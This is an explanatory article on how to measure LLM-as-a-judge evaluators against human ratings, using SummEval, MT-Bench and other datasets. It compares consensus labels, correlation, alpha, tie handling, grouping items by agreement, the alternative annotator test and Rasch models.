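Experts may disagree only mildly on many of the items without a majority. In SummEval's second round, experts rechecked scores only if they were more than two points apart. Seven of the ten possible sets of three different scores have a gap that large. The other three (1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 4; and 3, 4, 5) would not have been rechecked, so they are probably common among the final ratings. In each of them, the median and the mean both equal the middle score, which is at most one point from any expert's score. Using that score as the label would do less damage than discarding the item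 or choosing one of the three scores arbitrarily.

### What each rule assumes about the scale

The majority rule treats scores as unordered categories. It ignores the fact that 4 is closer to 5 than 1 is, so 5, 5, 4 and 5, 5, 1 both get the label 5. This suits a question such as which of two answers is better, but on a quality scale it discards information that the raters gave.

The median uses only the order of the scores. Taking the mean also means assuming that the steps between scores are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 4 to 5. Elangovan and colleagues describe a long-running debate over whether rating scales justify that assumption. On an agreement scale, for instance, the step from "neutral" to "agree" may differ in size from the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

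Unequal steps between ratings can reverse a comparison of means. On the ordinary scale, ratings of 5, 5 and 1 have a lower mean than 4, 4 and 4 (3.67 against 4). If the step from 4 to 5 is really three times as large as the others, a 5 should count as 7, and the first mean rises to 5 while the second stays at 4. The order of the medians is the same on both scales. SummEval's consistency ratings plausibly have unequal steps, since almost none of them are 4s.

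If a summary's ratings are 5, 5 and 1, the 1 lowers the mean from 5 to 3.67 but leaves the median at 5. The median is the better label if the 1 was a slip, and the mean is better if it was a considered judgment.

The mean is more useful for ranking summaries because it allows finer distinctions. The median has only five possible values, so at least 320 of the 1,600 summaries must share one, whereas the mean has 13. The choice between median and mean can therefore change an evaluator's correlation with the human ratings, even though the ratings are the same.

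### When one label is enough

A single label loses no information about the ratings when all the raters agree. Full agreement is rare for coherence and relevance but much more common for consistency and fluency, where most of the experts' ratings are 5.

Labels can also be adequate when researchers average them over many items to rank systems. Each system's average in SummEval comes from 300 expert ratings of 100 summaries, so one expert's mistake or unusual preference on one summary has little effect. Fabbri and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues, which found that inconsistent human ratings barely affected the ranking of systems but made the ranking of individual summaries unstable.

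Combining several ratings into one label can more easily obscure the difference between two systems when their scores are close. On coherence, the best and worst systems in SummEval are nearly two points apart, so a different consensus rule is unlikely to reverse their order. But the best system, BART, is only 0.02 points ahead of LEAD-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article. That is a total difference of about 6 points over 300 ratings.

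Averaging over many summaries cancels random errors but not distortions caused by the rule that combines ratings into a label. Suppose every summary from one system gets 5, 5 and 1, and every summary from another gets 4, 4 and 4. The first system wins 5 to 4 by majority or median but loses 3.67 to 4 by the mean, and adding more summaries would not resolve the disagreement. If the label for each summary is the mean, the system's average is the average of all its ratings. The majority and median rules discard the outvoted ratings before the system's average is calculated.

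Elangovan and colleagues accept that even one rating per item may be enough to decide which of two language models is better, if people overwhelmingly prefer one. Their MT-Bench data, in which people choose between two chatbots' answers, include a clear case and a close one. They kept only comparisons with at least three human ratings. In the clear case, GPT-3.5 beat Alpaca-13B, a much weaker chatbot, in 79% of 52 comparisons by majority vote, and in 92% of the 26 comparisons on which all the raters agreed.

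By majority label, Claude-v1 came out ahead of GPT-3.5, winning 39% of their 36 comparisons (ties were also possible). On the 14 comparisons where the raters were unanimous, however, GPT-3.5 won 64%. Claude's lead came entirely from comparisons on which raters disagreed, and a majority label counts a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) raises the same objection to majority votes among repeated answers from a single model. Fourteen comparisons are too few to show that GPT-3.5 was the better chatbot, but the majority labels alone don't show how contested Claude's lead was.

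## Scoring an evaluator against the single label

Once each item has a reference label, researchers test an evaluator by comparing its scores with the labels, mostly using accuracy, rank correlation or alpha. An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another, because each statistic counts different things as errors.

### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items for which the evaluator returns exactly the reference label. It suits questions with a few unordered answers, such as whether a summary contains a factual error. On a five-point scale it is crude, since a 4 for a summary labelled 5 counts as an error just as a 1 does. It doesn't work for ROUGE and other evaluators whose scores are not on the raters' scale.

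High accuracy also means little when most outputs have the same label. A judge that accepted every SummEval summary as consistent would match the experts on 90.4% of them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

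The two rates can also correct a judge's overall verdict. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If half of a chatbot's answers are correct, the judge accepts 45% + 15% = 60% of them. Lee and colleagues reverse this calculation with a formula from 1978,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. Here the result is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.5, the true share. To estimate the two rates, researchers need some answers with human labels. The method assumes that people agree on those labels or that a fixed rule has settled their disagreements.

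### System-level and summary-level correlation

Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any evaluator, but researchers have to decide what to rank. For a *system-level* correlation on SummEval, they average each system's scores over the 100 articles and compare the order of the 16 averages. For a *summary-level* correlation, they rank the 16 summaries of one article, calculate the correlation, do the same for every other article and average the 100 results. With $S$ systems and $A$ articles,

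$$C_{\text{system}} = c\big((\bar{x}_i)_{i=1}^{S},\, (\bar{z}_i)_{i=1}^{S}\big), \qquad C_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} c\big((x_{ij})_{i=1}^{S},\, (z_{ij})_{i=1}^{S}\big).$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the evaluator's score for system $i$ on article $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the label, a bar means an average over articles, and $c$ is a correlation coefficient such as Kendall's tau.

The two can differ completely, as in this invented example with three systems and two articles:

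| System | Article 1: label | Article 1: evaluator | Article 2: label | Article 2: evaluator | Average label | Average evaluator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The evaluator's averages put the systems in the same order as the human averages, so the system-level tau is 1. The evaluator orders two of the three pairs correctly for article 1 (tau of 1/3) and one of three for article 2 (−1/3), so the summary-level tau, which is the average of the two, is 0. A developer could use this evaluator to choose a system, but it would be useless for picking out the bad summaries.

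Elangovan and colleagues found a similar result in 38 MT-Bench comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where the human majority preferred GPT-4's answer 53% of the time. GPT-4 as the judge matched the majority label on 61% of the comparisons, and Claude 3 Sonnet on only 50%. Yet Sonnet's estimate of how often GPT-4 won was off by 8 percentage points, while the GPT-4 judge's was off by 21, because Sonnet's errors in opposite directions came closer to cancelling out.

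Averaging also removes noise from the labels. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) uses a single user's vote as the label when comparing two responses. In 2,351 comparisons, three inexpensive judges all disagreed with the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but perfect judges would also all disagree with the vote whenever the user preferred the worse response. When the researchers compared whole systems, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion among 23 pairs, which suggests that votes for the worse response explain a good part of the 15.8%.

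System-level correlation rests on very few data points. Gao and colleagues repeatedly split the inputs of each dataset into random halves, ranked 32 evaluators on each half and measured how well the two rankings matched. With Spearman's rho, the average match was 0.49 for system-level correlations, 0.74 for summary-level ones and 0.77 when they pooled all the outputs. SummEval has 16 systems and some of the other datasets have only five or six, so a system-level result can easily change with the choice of articles.

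### Alpha between judge and label

Researchers also calculate alpha by treating the judge and the label as two raters. Unlike rank correlation, alpha falls when a judge is consistently too strict. If four items have labels of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Spearman's rho is 1 but alpha is about 0.71. The squared difference between judge and label is 1 on each item, and the average squared difference across all pairs of the eight scores is about 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43.

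A judge that rarely gives the lowest or highest score has the same problem. Elangovan and colleagues tested Mistral Large 2 on SummEval's coherence ratings, using the median human rating as the label. Mistral never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although more than 24% of the summaries had a human median of 5. Its Spearman correlation was 0.56 and its alpha was 0.49. The difference was much larger for G-Eval, which had a correlation of 0.53 and an alpha of 0.31.

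Because alpha corrects for chance, it can also be low when one answer is very common, even if the judge nearly always matches the label. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers agreed on 88% of the decisions about fiscal policy, with an alpha of 0.73, and on 90% of those about commercial issues, with an alpha of only 0.37, because few of the texts were about commercial issues. In an extreme case from Elangovan and colleagues, a judge matched the majority on 97% of decisions about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, but alpha was −0.01. SummEval's consistency and fluency ratings are also heavily skewed, so a low alpha on them doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is bad.

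A more basic objection to using alpha here is that it measures the reliability of interchangeable raters and corrects for the agreement that random guessing would produce. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a judge is not interchangeable with the people who supply the labels, and that its errors are mostly systematic, meaning that it repeats them if researchers rerun the test.

### Ties on a five-point scale

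Rank correlation works best when every item has a different score, which can't happen when 1,600 summaries share five possible labels. On consistency, about 80% of pairs of summaries have the same majority label.

The simple version of Kendall's tau divides by all pairs, including tied ones. Suppose four summaries have the labels 5, 5, 4 and 3. Five of the six pairs differ, so even an evaluator that returned exactly these labels would get only 5/6, or 0.83. Both Gao and colleagues and Elangovan and colleagues therefore use a version called tau-b,

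$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_z)}},$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and in opposite orders, $T_x$ is the number of pairs that only the evaluator ties, and $T_z$ the number that only the labels tie. An exact copy of the labels now gets 1.

An evaluator that gives the same four summaries 4.9, 4.7, 4.1 and 3.2 orders all five untied pairs correctly. Its tau-b is still $5/\sqrt{5 \times 6} \approx 0.91$, because it gives different scores to two summaries with the same label. If the labels are medians, the different scores may be justified. The two summaries could have ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 5, 5, 1, which both have a median of 5, and the evaluator would lose points for a difference that also appears in the ratings.

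An unsure judge can get a higher tau-b by using fewer distinct scores. If it gives these summaries 5, 5, 5 and 3, its tau-b is 0.77. If it instead separated the third summary from the first two, its tau-b would be 1 if it ranked the third below them and 0.2 if it ranked the third above them. Choosing between those two rankings at random would give an average of 0.6. Some of the difference in tau-b between two judges can therefore come from how often they repeat the same score.

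If all the labels are equal, there is no order to compare, so the correlation is undefined. This happened to Elangovan and colleagues with 60 chatbot replies that people had rated for naturalness from 1 to 3, because every reply had a median rating of 3.

How ties are counted can also determine whether a judge appears to do better than people. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a judge compares attempts to rebuild a scientific figure as an editable PowerPoint slide. When a person preferred one of two attempts, the judge's scores favoured the same one 72.4% of the time, whereas two people agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had compared. But in about 30% of the human answers, the person had no preference. Counting these ties as a third possible answer lowers the judge's agreement to between 51% and 53%. If the 59.1% also counts ties as answers, people agree with each other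 more often than the judge agrees with them.

### Agreement with the majority

Researchers often support a judge by reporting that it agrees with the majority of raters more than the raters agree with one another. A judge that is exactly as good as one rater can also achieve this, so the result doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three raters and a judge each get it right 70% of the time, independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

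$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of the items. The majority of three is right more often than any one of them, because one person's error can be outvoted:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 78.4\%.$$

The judge agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, so on

$$0.7 \times 0.784 + 0.3 \times 0.216 \approx 61\%$$

of the items. The three percentage points between 58% and 61% come entirely from the better label. With five raters, the judge's figure rises to 63%, and with very many it approaches 70%, while two raters still agree 58% of the time.

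A fair comparison would put a fourth rater in the judge's place, and that rater would also agree with the majority 61% of the time. One of the original three raters agrees with the majority 79% of the time, but this overstates how well people do, because each of the three helped decide the majority.

Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how high a judge's correlation could go by drawing single ratings at random and comparing them with the combined ratings of everyone, including the person drawn. This comparison favours people because each rating is partly compared with itself. For NewsRoom, another set of rated news summaries, it gave an upper bound of 0.62, although the raters' alpha was only 0.11. Three people rating at random would each have a correlation of about 0.58 with the mean of their own three ratings, since each rating makes up a third of it. The bound is therefore weak evidence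 that people rate NewsRoom summaries consistently, and GPT-4o's correlation of 0.59 is hard to interpret as falling short of human performance.

Researchers still use the comparison that favours the judge. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts score 30 outputs from a drug discovery assistant at AstraZeneca. Their chosen judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts' majority vote more closely than pairs of experts agreed with each other. They caution that the comparison is "not symmetric", because the majority vote removes noise from individual ratings. They also ran the judge three times and took its majority answer, which removes some of the judge's noise.

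The majority label can also hide disagreement about what the instructions mean. When the experts rated whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope, one marked 1 of the 30 outputs as below target and another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues note that the more lenient readings dominated the vote. A judge that closely matched the majority label would therefore be applying the more lenient reading of the rule.

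Errors in the majority label also limit the correction that Lee and colleagues describe. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, and the judge and each of the three raters are again right 70% of the time. The judge accepts 62% of the answers, and the majority of the raters accepts 67%. If researchers measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity against the majority labels, the correction raises the estimate from 62% to 67%, well below the true 80%.

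The example assumes that the question has a right answer and that errors are independent. When everybody gets the same items wrong, a majority vote removes fewer errors and the judge's apparent advantage changes. When there is no right answer, as is often the case with coherence, agreement with the majority measures only how typical the judge's opinions are.

### Grouping items by how much people agree

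Elangovan and colleagues asked whether noisy labels make judges look better than they are. They used SummEval, the sentence-pair datasets SNLI and MNLI, the chatbot comparisons in MT-Bench, and several smaller datasets from the collection of Bavaresco and colleagues. They tested G-Eval, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 on SummEval; Sonnet, Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B on SNLI and MNLI; and GPT-4 and Sonnet on MT-Bench. These models are old, but the question of how to test a judge applies equally to newer ones.

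They had most of the judges rate each item 20 times, then took the majority answer for categories and the median for scales. They grouped the items by the share of human ratings that matched the human label. Within each group, they calculated alpha among the human raters and between the judge and the label.

On one part of MNLI, the human–human alpha was 0.70 and Sonnet's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, so the judge seemed at least as good as a person. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the human–human alpha was 1.00 and Sonnet's was 0.83. On the items where people agreed least, the two alphas were 0.04 and 0.37. The researchers found the same pattern for other judges and datasets, except in some very small groups. They concluded that judges appear to match the human majority largely because the labels are noisy.

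The results for Mistral on SummEval's coherence ratings look even more striking:

| Coherence items | Human–human alpha | Mistral's alpha with the median | Mistral's Spearman correlation with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Experts all equal | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Two equal, one different | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Experts all different | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

By alpha, Mistral is far worse than people where the experts agree and far better where they don't.

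Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human raters and a labeller that answered at random. As the raters disagreed on a larger share of the items, the random labeller appeared to do better than they did.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Suppose the question has two equally common answers and the raters disagree on a share $u$ of the items. Chance alone would make them disagree on half, so their alpha is about

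$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{u}{0.5} = 1 - 2u.$$

The random labeller has an alpha of about 0 with any label, so it gets a higher alpha than the raters once they disagree on more than half of the items, which is worse than chance. Such frequent disagreement would be unusual in a whole dataset, but it is guaranteed in a group that contains only disputed items.

### How much of the gap comes from the grouping

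The grouping determines much of the human–human agreement. If researchers select only items on which all the raters agree, human–human alpha is always 1.00, as long as more than one answer occurs across the items, and no imperfect judge can match it. Selecting disputed items lowers the agreement. In QAGS, one of the smaller datasets, each summary has three yes-or-no ratings of factual consistency. When the vote is two to one, exactly one of the three pairs of raters agrees. If only these items are selected, Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance by treating all answers as equally likely, must be −0.33, the value Elangovan and colleagues report.

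The earlier example with a judge exactly as good as one rater makes the effect easy to see:

| Items | Share of items | Raters agree with each other | Judge agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters agree | 37% | 100% | 67% |
| Two against one | 63% | 33% | 58% |
| All | 100% | 58% | 61% |

The judge seems much worse than people on the unanimous items and much better on the others, although it and each person have the same 70% chance of being right. The gap within a group therefore can't show that a judge is worse than a person. It can show that the judge doesn't reproduce the majority, which is the claim Elangovan and colleagues set out to test, but a fourth human rater would also fail that test.

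Comparing the judge's own results across groups avoids this problem, since the judge's answers don't affect how the items are grouped. In the example, its agreement rises from 58% on disputed items to 67% on unanimous ones. Sonnet's alpha on MNLI also rises with human agreement. Mistral's alpha on coherence instead falls from 0.55 where the experts all differ to 0.35 where they agree, which looks like a real failure on the clearest cases.

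Spearman's correlation doesn't support that reading. Mistral's correlation is 0.57 where the experts all differ and 0.62 where they agree, so it ranks the clear cases slightly better. The most likely explanation is that Mistral tends to avoid scores of 1 and 5. Three different ratings always have a median of 2, 3 or 4, the scores Mistral tends to give. The experts agree most often at the ends of the scale, where Mistral's scores are too close to the middle. This lowers alpha but affects the ranking less.

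The other results on SummEval fit this explanation. For all three judges, on both coherence and relevance, the Spearman correlation is higher where the experts agree than where they all differ. On relevance, Mistral's correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.71. Alpha falls only on coherence, for Mistral and G-Eval.

A different way of grouping the texts removes most of the selection problem. Nakamura and colleagues had three human coders and 13 language models answer yes-or-no questions about political texts. They called a text clear if two of the coders agreed and ambiguous if those two didn't, then compared the models with the third coder, whose answer hadn't affected the grouping. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

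The agreement rates they report for each task imply that the third coder matched the other two on clear texts about 92% of the time in the first set of tasks and 81% in the second. The models were therefore three points behind people in the first set and level with them in the second. This comparison still slightly favours the people, because an answer that two coders share is more reliable than one coder's. The tasks are yes-or-no questions, and ratings of summaries might give a different result. But most of the large gap on clear texts disappears when the grouping doesn't force the human figure to be perfect.

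Grouping is still useful for comparing a judge's performance on different datasets. Elangovan and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on QAGS and on the understandability of chatbot replies. Its kappa with the human majority was 0.74 on QAGS and 0.93 on the replies, but people were unanimous on 66% of the QAGS items and 97% of the replies. On unanimous items alone, kappa was 0.87 and 0.93, so much of the difference came from QAGS's larger share of disputed items.

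Unanimous items are also a good place to look for a judge's mistakes, because when all the people agree, a judge that repeatedly disagrees with them is probably wrong. In one example from SNLI, the first sentence describes three women in dress suits walking by a building, and the second describes three women travelling by foot. All five people answered that the second follows from the first. Llama 3.1 8B answered every time that the first neither implies nor contradicts the second.

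### How the choice of label changes the result

Elangovan and colleagues also compared medians with means. In their most prominent example, using means instead of medians raises a Spearman correlation from 0.49 to 0.60, and they ask which number better represents the data. The increase alone does not show that the median discarded important human disagreement.

But the example is Sonnet's correlation on the relevance items where all three experts gave the same score. If the ratings are 4, 4 and 4, the median and the mean are both 4, so changing the rule doesn't change the human labels. The whole increase comes from replacing the median of Sonnet's 20 ratings with their mean. The median of 20 whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 has nine possible values and the mean has 81, so the mean can give different scores to many summaries that tie under the median.

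Gao and colleagues found a similar effect when they had GPT-4 Turbo rate each SummEval item up to ten times and averaged the results. Pearson and Spearman correlations rose as the number of possible averages grew, but Kendall's tau and the system-level correlations hardly changed. Part of the increase may also come from averaging out randomness in the model's answers. Either way, comparing one judge's median with another judge's mean can give the second judge an advantage unrelated to human opinion.

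Changing the human label can also change which judge ranks first. On the relevance items where the experts all differed, Mistral had the highest Spearman correlation with the median rating, at 0.42, ahead of G-Eval at 0.40 and Sonnet at 0.36. When Elangovan and colleagues used a single expert's rating as the label, Sonnet came first in their main results, at 0.22. G-Eval came first in their fuller results, at 0.31, apparently with a different draw of experts.

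Even a stable label can lead to the wrong choice of judge, because it doesn't record which other scores the raters considered reasonable. Elangovan and colleagues give a small invented example:

| Judge A | Judge B | Human ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2, 3, 3 | 3 |

Judge A always gives a score that some rater gave, and judge B never does. Both judges' scores are always one point away from the median, and both judges have an alpha of −0.06. Spearman's correlation is 0 for judge A and 0.87 for judge B, so it ranks judge B higher even though no rater gave the scores that judge B did. Binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares distributions of ratings, ranks judge A higher.

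## Scoring an evaluator against individual raters

Researchers can avoid choosing a consensus rule by keeping the raters separate. They can put the evaluator in one rater's place and check whether its scores agree with the other raters' scores as well as that person's did. They can also fit a statistical model that estimates how strict each rater is. Both methods use every individual rating, but neither compares the evaluator with the distribution of human ratings.

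### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed their test for researchers who want to replace a human rater with a judge. They leave out one rater at a time and measure how far that person's ratings and the judge's each are from those of the remaining raters. They recommend at least three raters, because with only two, the only standard would be one person's habits.

For numerical ratings, the distance between a score $s$ and the ratings of everyone except rater $j$ is

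$$D_{ij}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq j}(s - y_{ik})^2},$$

where $y_{ik}$ is the rating that person $k$ gave item $i$ and $N$ is the number of raters. For unordered categories, Calderon and colleagues instead use the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer.

Take again the summary with coherence ratings of 5, 5 and 2, and suppose the judge gives it a 4:

| Rater left out | Remaining ratings | Distance of that rater | Distance of the judge |
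|---|---|---|---|
| First (5) | 5, 2 | 2.12 | 1.58 |
| Second (5) | 5, 2 | 2.12 | 1.58 |
| Third (2) | 5, 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The judge's 4 is closer in all three comparisons, although no rater gave the summary that score. A 5 would tie with the first two raters and beat the third. Even a 2 would tie with all three, and only a 1 would lose. If all three ratings were 5, however, a 5 would tie with every rater and any other score would lose to every rater. The test is therefore lenient when raters disagree widely, as they do here, and strict when they agree.

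### From single items to a verdict

Let $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the others as rater $j$ is, and $\rho_j^{\text{human}}$ the share on which rater $j$ is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against rater $j$ if a t-test supports

$$\rho_j^{\text{judge}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon.$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ is there because a judge is cheaper than a person, so researchers may accept one that is slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose the judge is closer on 35% of items, the rater is closer on 50%, and they tie on 15%. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.50 and the rater's is 0.65. The judge is 0.15 behind, which is within the allowance for experts.

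The t-test checks whether chance could explain such a result:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar d_j - \varepsilon}{s_j/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\bar d_j$ is the gap between the human and judge shares, $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and $n$ is the number of items. In the example, $s_j$ is about 0.91. With 1,600 items, $t_j$ is about −2.2, and a judge whose true gap was exactly 0.2 would do at least this well only about 1.4% of the time. With 100 items, $t_j$ is −0.55 and the judge doesn't win.

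Testing against several raters gives the judge several chances of a lucky win, so Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%, even though the tests share data. With three raters, they sort the three p-values (the probabilities of doing so well by luck) from smallest to largest and compare them with about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as a win, and so do all the smaller ones. If the judge in the example had a p-value of 0.014 against each rater, the third would be below 0.027, so all three would count as wins.

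The *winning rate* is the share of raters the judge wins against:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}(\text{the judge wins against rater } j).$$

A judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5, so with three raters it must win against at least two. To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues prefer the average of $\rho_j^{\text{judge}}$, which they call the *average advantage probability*. It estimates how often the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen rater.

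The t-test needs at least 30 items. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 are usually enough when the allowance $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and that judges usually need 100 to 150 when it is 0.1. Across ten datasets, nearly every judge they examined failed when $\varepsilon$ was below 0.05, and nearly every one passed when it was above 0.3, except on SummEval. A reported pass is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\varepsilon$.

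The winning rate is also coarse when there are few raters. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used the test on two judges, with three raters, 50 items per task and an allowance of 0.15. One judge had an average advantage probability of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the raters, and won against two of the three. The other judge's average was only slightly higher than the raters', at 0.897 compared with 0.885, but it won against all three.

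### Results on SummEval

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on the expert ratings with an allowance of 0.2. When they pooled the four qualities, no model passed without examples in its prompt. The table below gives the results for each quality separately, which are more informative. Each cell shows the winning rate, then the average advantage probability, and passes are in bold.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
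|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | **0.67** / 0.64 | 0 / 0.51 | 0 / 0.16 | 0 / 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | **0.67** / 0.66 | 0 / 0.32 | 0 / 0.15 | **0.67** / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | **1.00** / 0.75 | 0 / 0.44 | 0 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | **1.00** / 0.75 | 0 / 0.46 | 0 / 0.21 | **1.00** / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 | **1.00** / 0.70 | 0 / 0.68 | 0 / 0.20 | **1.00** / 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.33 / 0.58 | **1.00** / 0.87 | 0 / 0.48 | 0.33 / 0.56 |

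These models are old, but their results show how the test works. Most judges passed the test for coherence, where the experts often disagreed, and failed it for consistency and fluency, where nearly all the expert ratings are 5. When all three experts give a 5, a judge that gives a 4 loses to each of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 59% of the summaries a 4 for consistency and only 18% a 5. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so it could tell better summaries from worse ones, but it used the scale differently.

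Mistral was the only judge to pass on consistency. It gave 97% of the summaries a 5, and its correlation with the experts was just 0.10, the lowest of the six judges. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that always returned 5 would pass too. Such a judge would never lose to the left-out expert, whichever expert that was, on the 89% of summaries whose majority label is 5. It could therefore lose on at most 11% of the summaries, which is within an allowance of 20%.

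To fix this, they propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, calculated without the rater being tested. If 89% of the labels are 5 and 2% are 1, each item labelled 1 counts about 45 times as much as one labelled 5. Together, the few flawed summaries then count as much as the many good ones, and a judge that always returned 5 would no longer pass so easily.

Adding four rated examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4o mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77 on random sets of 100 SummEval items. The examples seem to have taught it how the experts use the scale, since its share of 5s for consistency rose from 31% to 84%. Its correlation with the experts over all four qualities rose only from 0.49 to 0.60.

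SummEval's second round of rating probably made the test harder for the judges to pass. In that round the experts saw one another's scores, which the judges did not, and so the experts agreed more closely than independent experts would have.

### When different people rate different items

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to rate many of the same items, which is unusual in crowdsourced data. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present a version that doesn't require knowing who gave which rating. They draw three human ratings for each item, replace one at random with the judge's score, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random samples of the items to allow for chance.

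With three ratings per item, the judge passes if replacing one rating with its score increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%. Human alpha on the sample of SummEval items was 0.60, so disagreement was 0.40 and could rise to 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores raised alpha to 0.65, so it passed. GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54 and GPT-5.6 Luna's to 0.52, so both failed.

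The best evidence that a pass is meaningful comes from a set of images with known correct labels, where the average rater was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did. But when human alpha is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

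### Separating a rater's severity from a summary's quality

A strict rater and a lenient one may agree on which summaries are better but score them differently. The two tests above count this difference as disagreement. A *many-facet Rasch model*, a method from educational testing, estimates each rater's severity and adjusts for it.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one such model to SummEval's eight human raters and another to the ratings of 17 language models. For neighbouring scores $c$ and $c+1$, the model is

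$$\log\frac{P(y = c+1)}{P(y = c)} = \theta_i - \lambda_r - \delta_q - \tau_c.$$

- $\theta_i$ is the overall quality of summary $i$.
- $\lambda_r$ is the severity of rater $r$.
- $\delta_q$ is how hard it is to get a high score on quality $q$, such as coherence.
- $\tau_c$ is the threshold between scores $c$ and $c+1$.

Suppose a summary has $\theta = 1$, and the values for the rated quality and for the threshold between 3 and 4 are both 0. When choosing between a 3 and a 4, a rater with severity 0 gives the 4 with odds of $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, which is about 73% of the time. A rater with severity 1 gives it 50% of the time, so a 4 from that rater is stronger evidence of a good summary. The model also allows unevenly spaced thresholds, whereas taking the mean treats every step on the scale as the same size.

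The 17 judges were open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Ministral. They had 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, which made them much smaller than the leading commercial models. Each rated every summary once on each quality, with randomness switched off. The typical error in predicting a single rating was similar for the two groups, at 0.89 points for the people and 0.83 for the judges. Both groups used all five scores, but in different proportions.

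The two models' estimates of summary quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.37. Cong and colleagues then measured how far each item's ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. They call the average absolute difference *residual hardness* and use it to find items that are difficult to judge. Across the 6,400 items, the correlation between human and judge hardness was only 0.09.

### Which items were hard

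Cong and colleagues called an item hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median, so about half of the items are hard for each group. The table shows how the hard items were spread across the four qualities.

| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

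Consistency was much harder for the judges than for the people, perhaps because it requires checking each statement against the article, while coherence was harder for the people. Summaries made of copied sentences were hard for the judges more often than for the people (51.8% of items against 38.9%).

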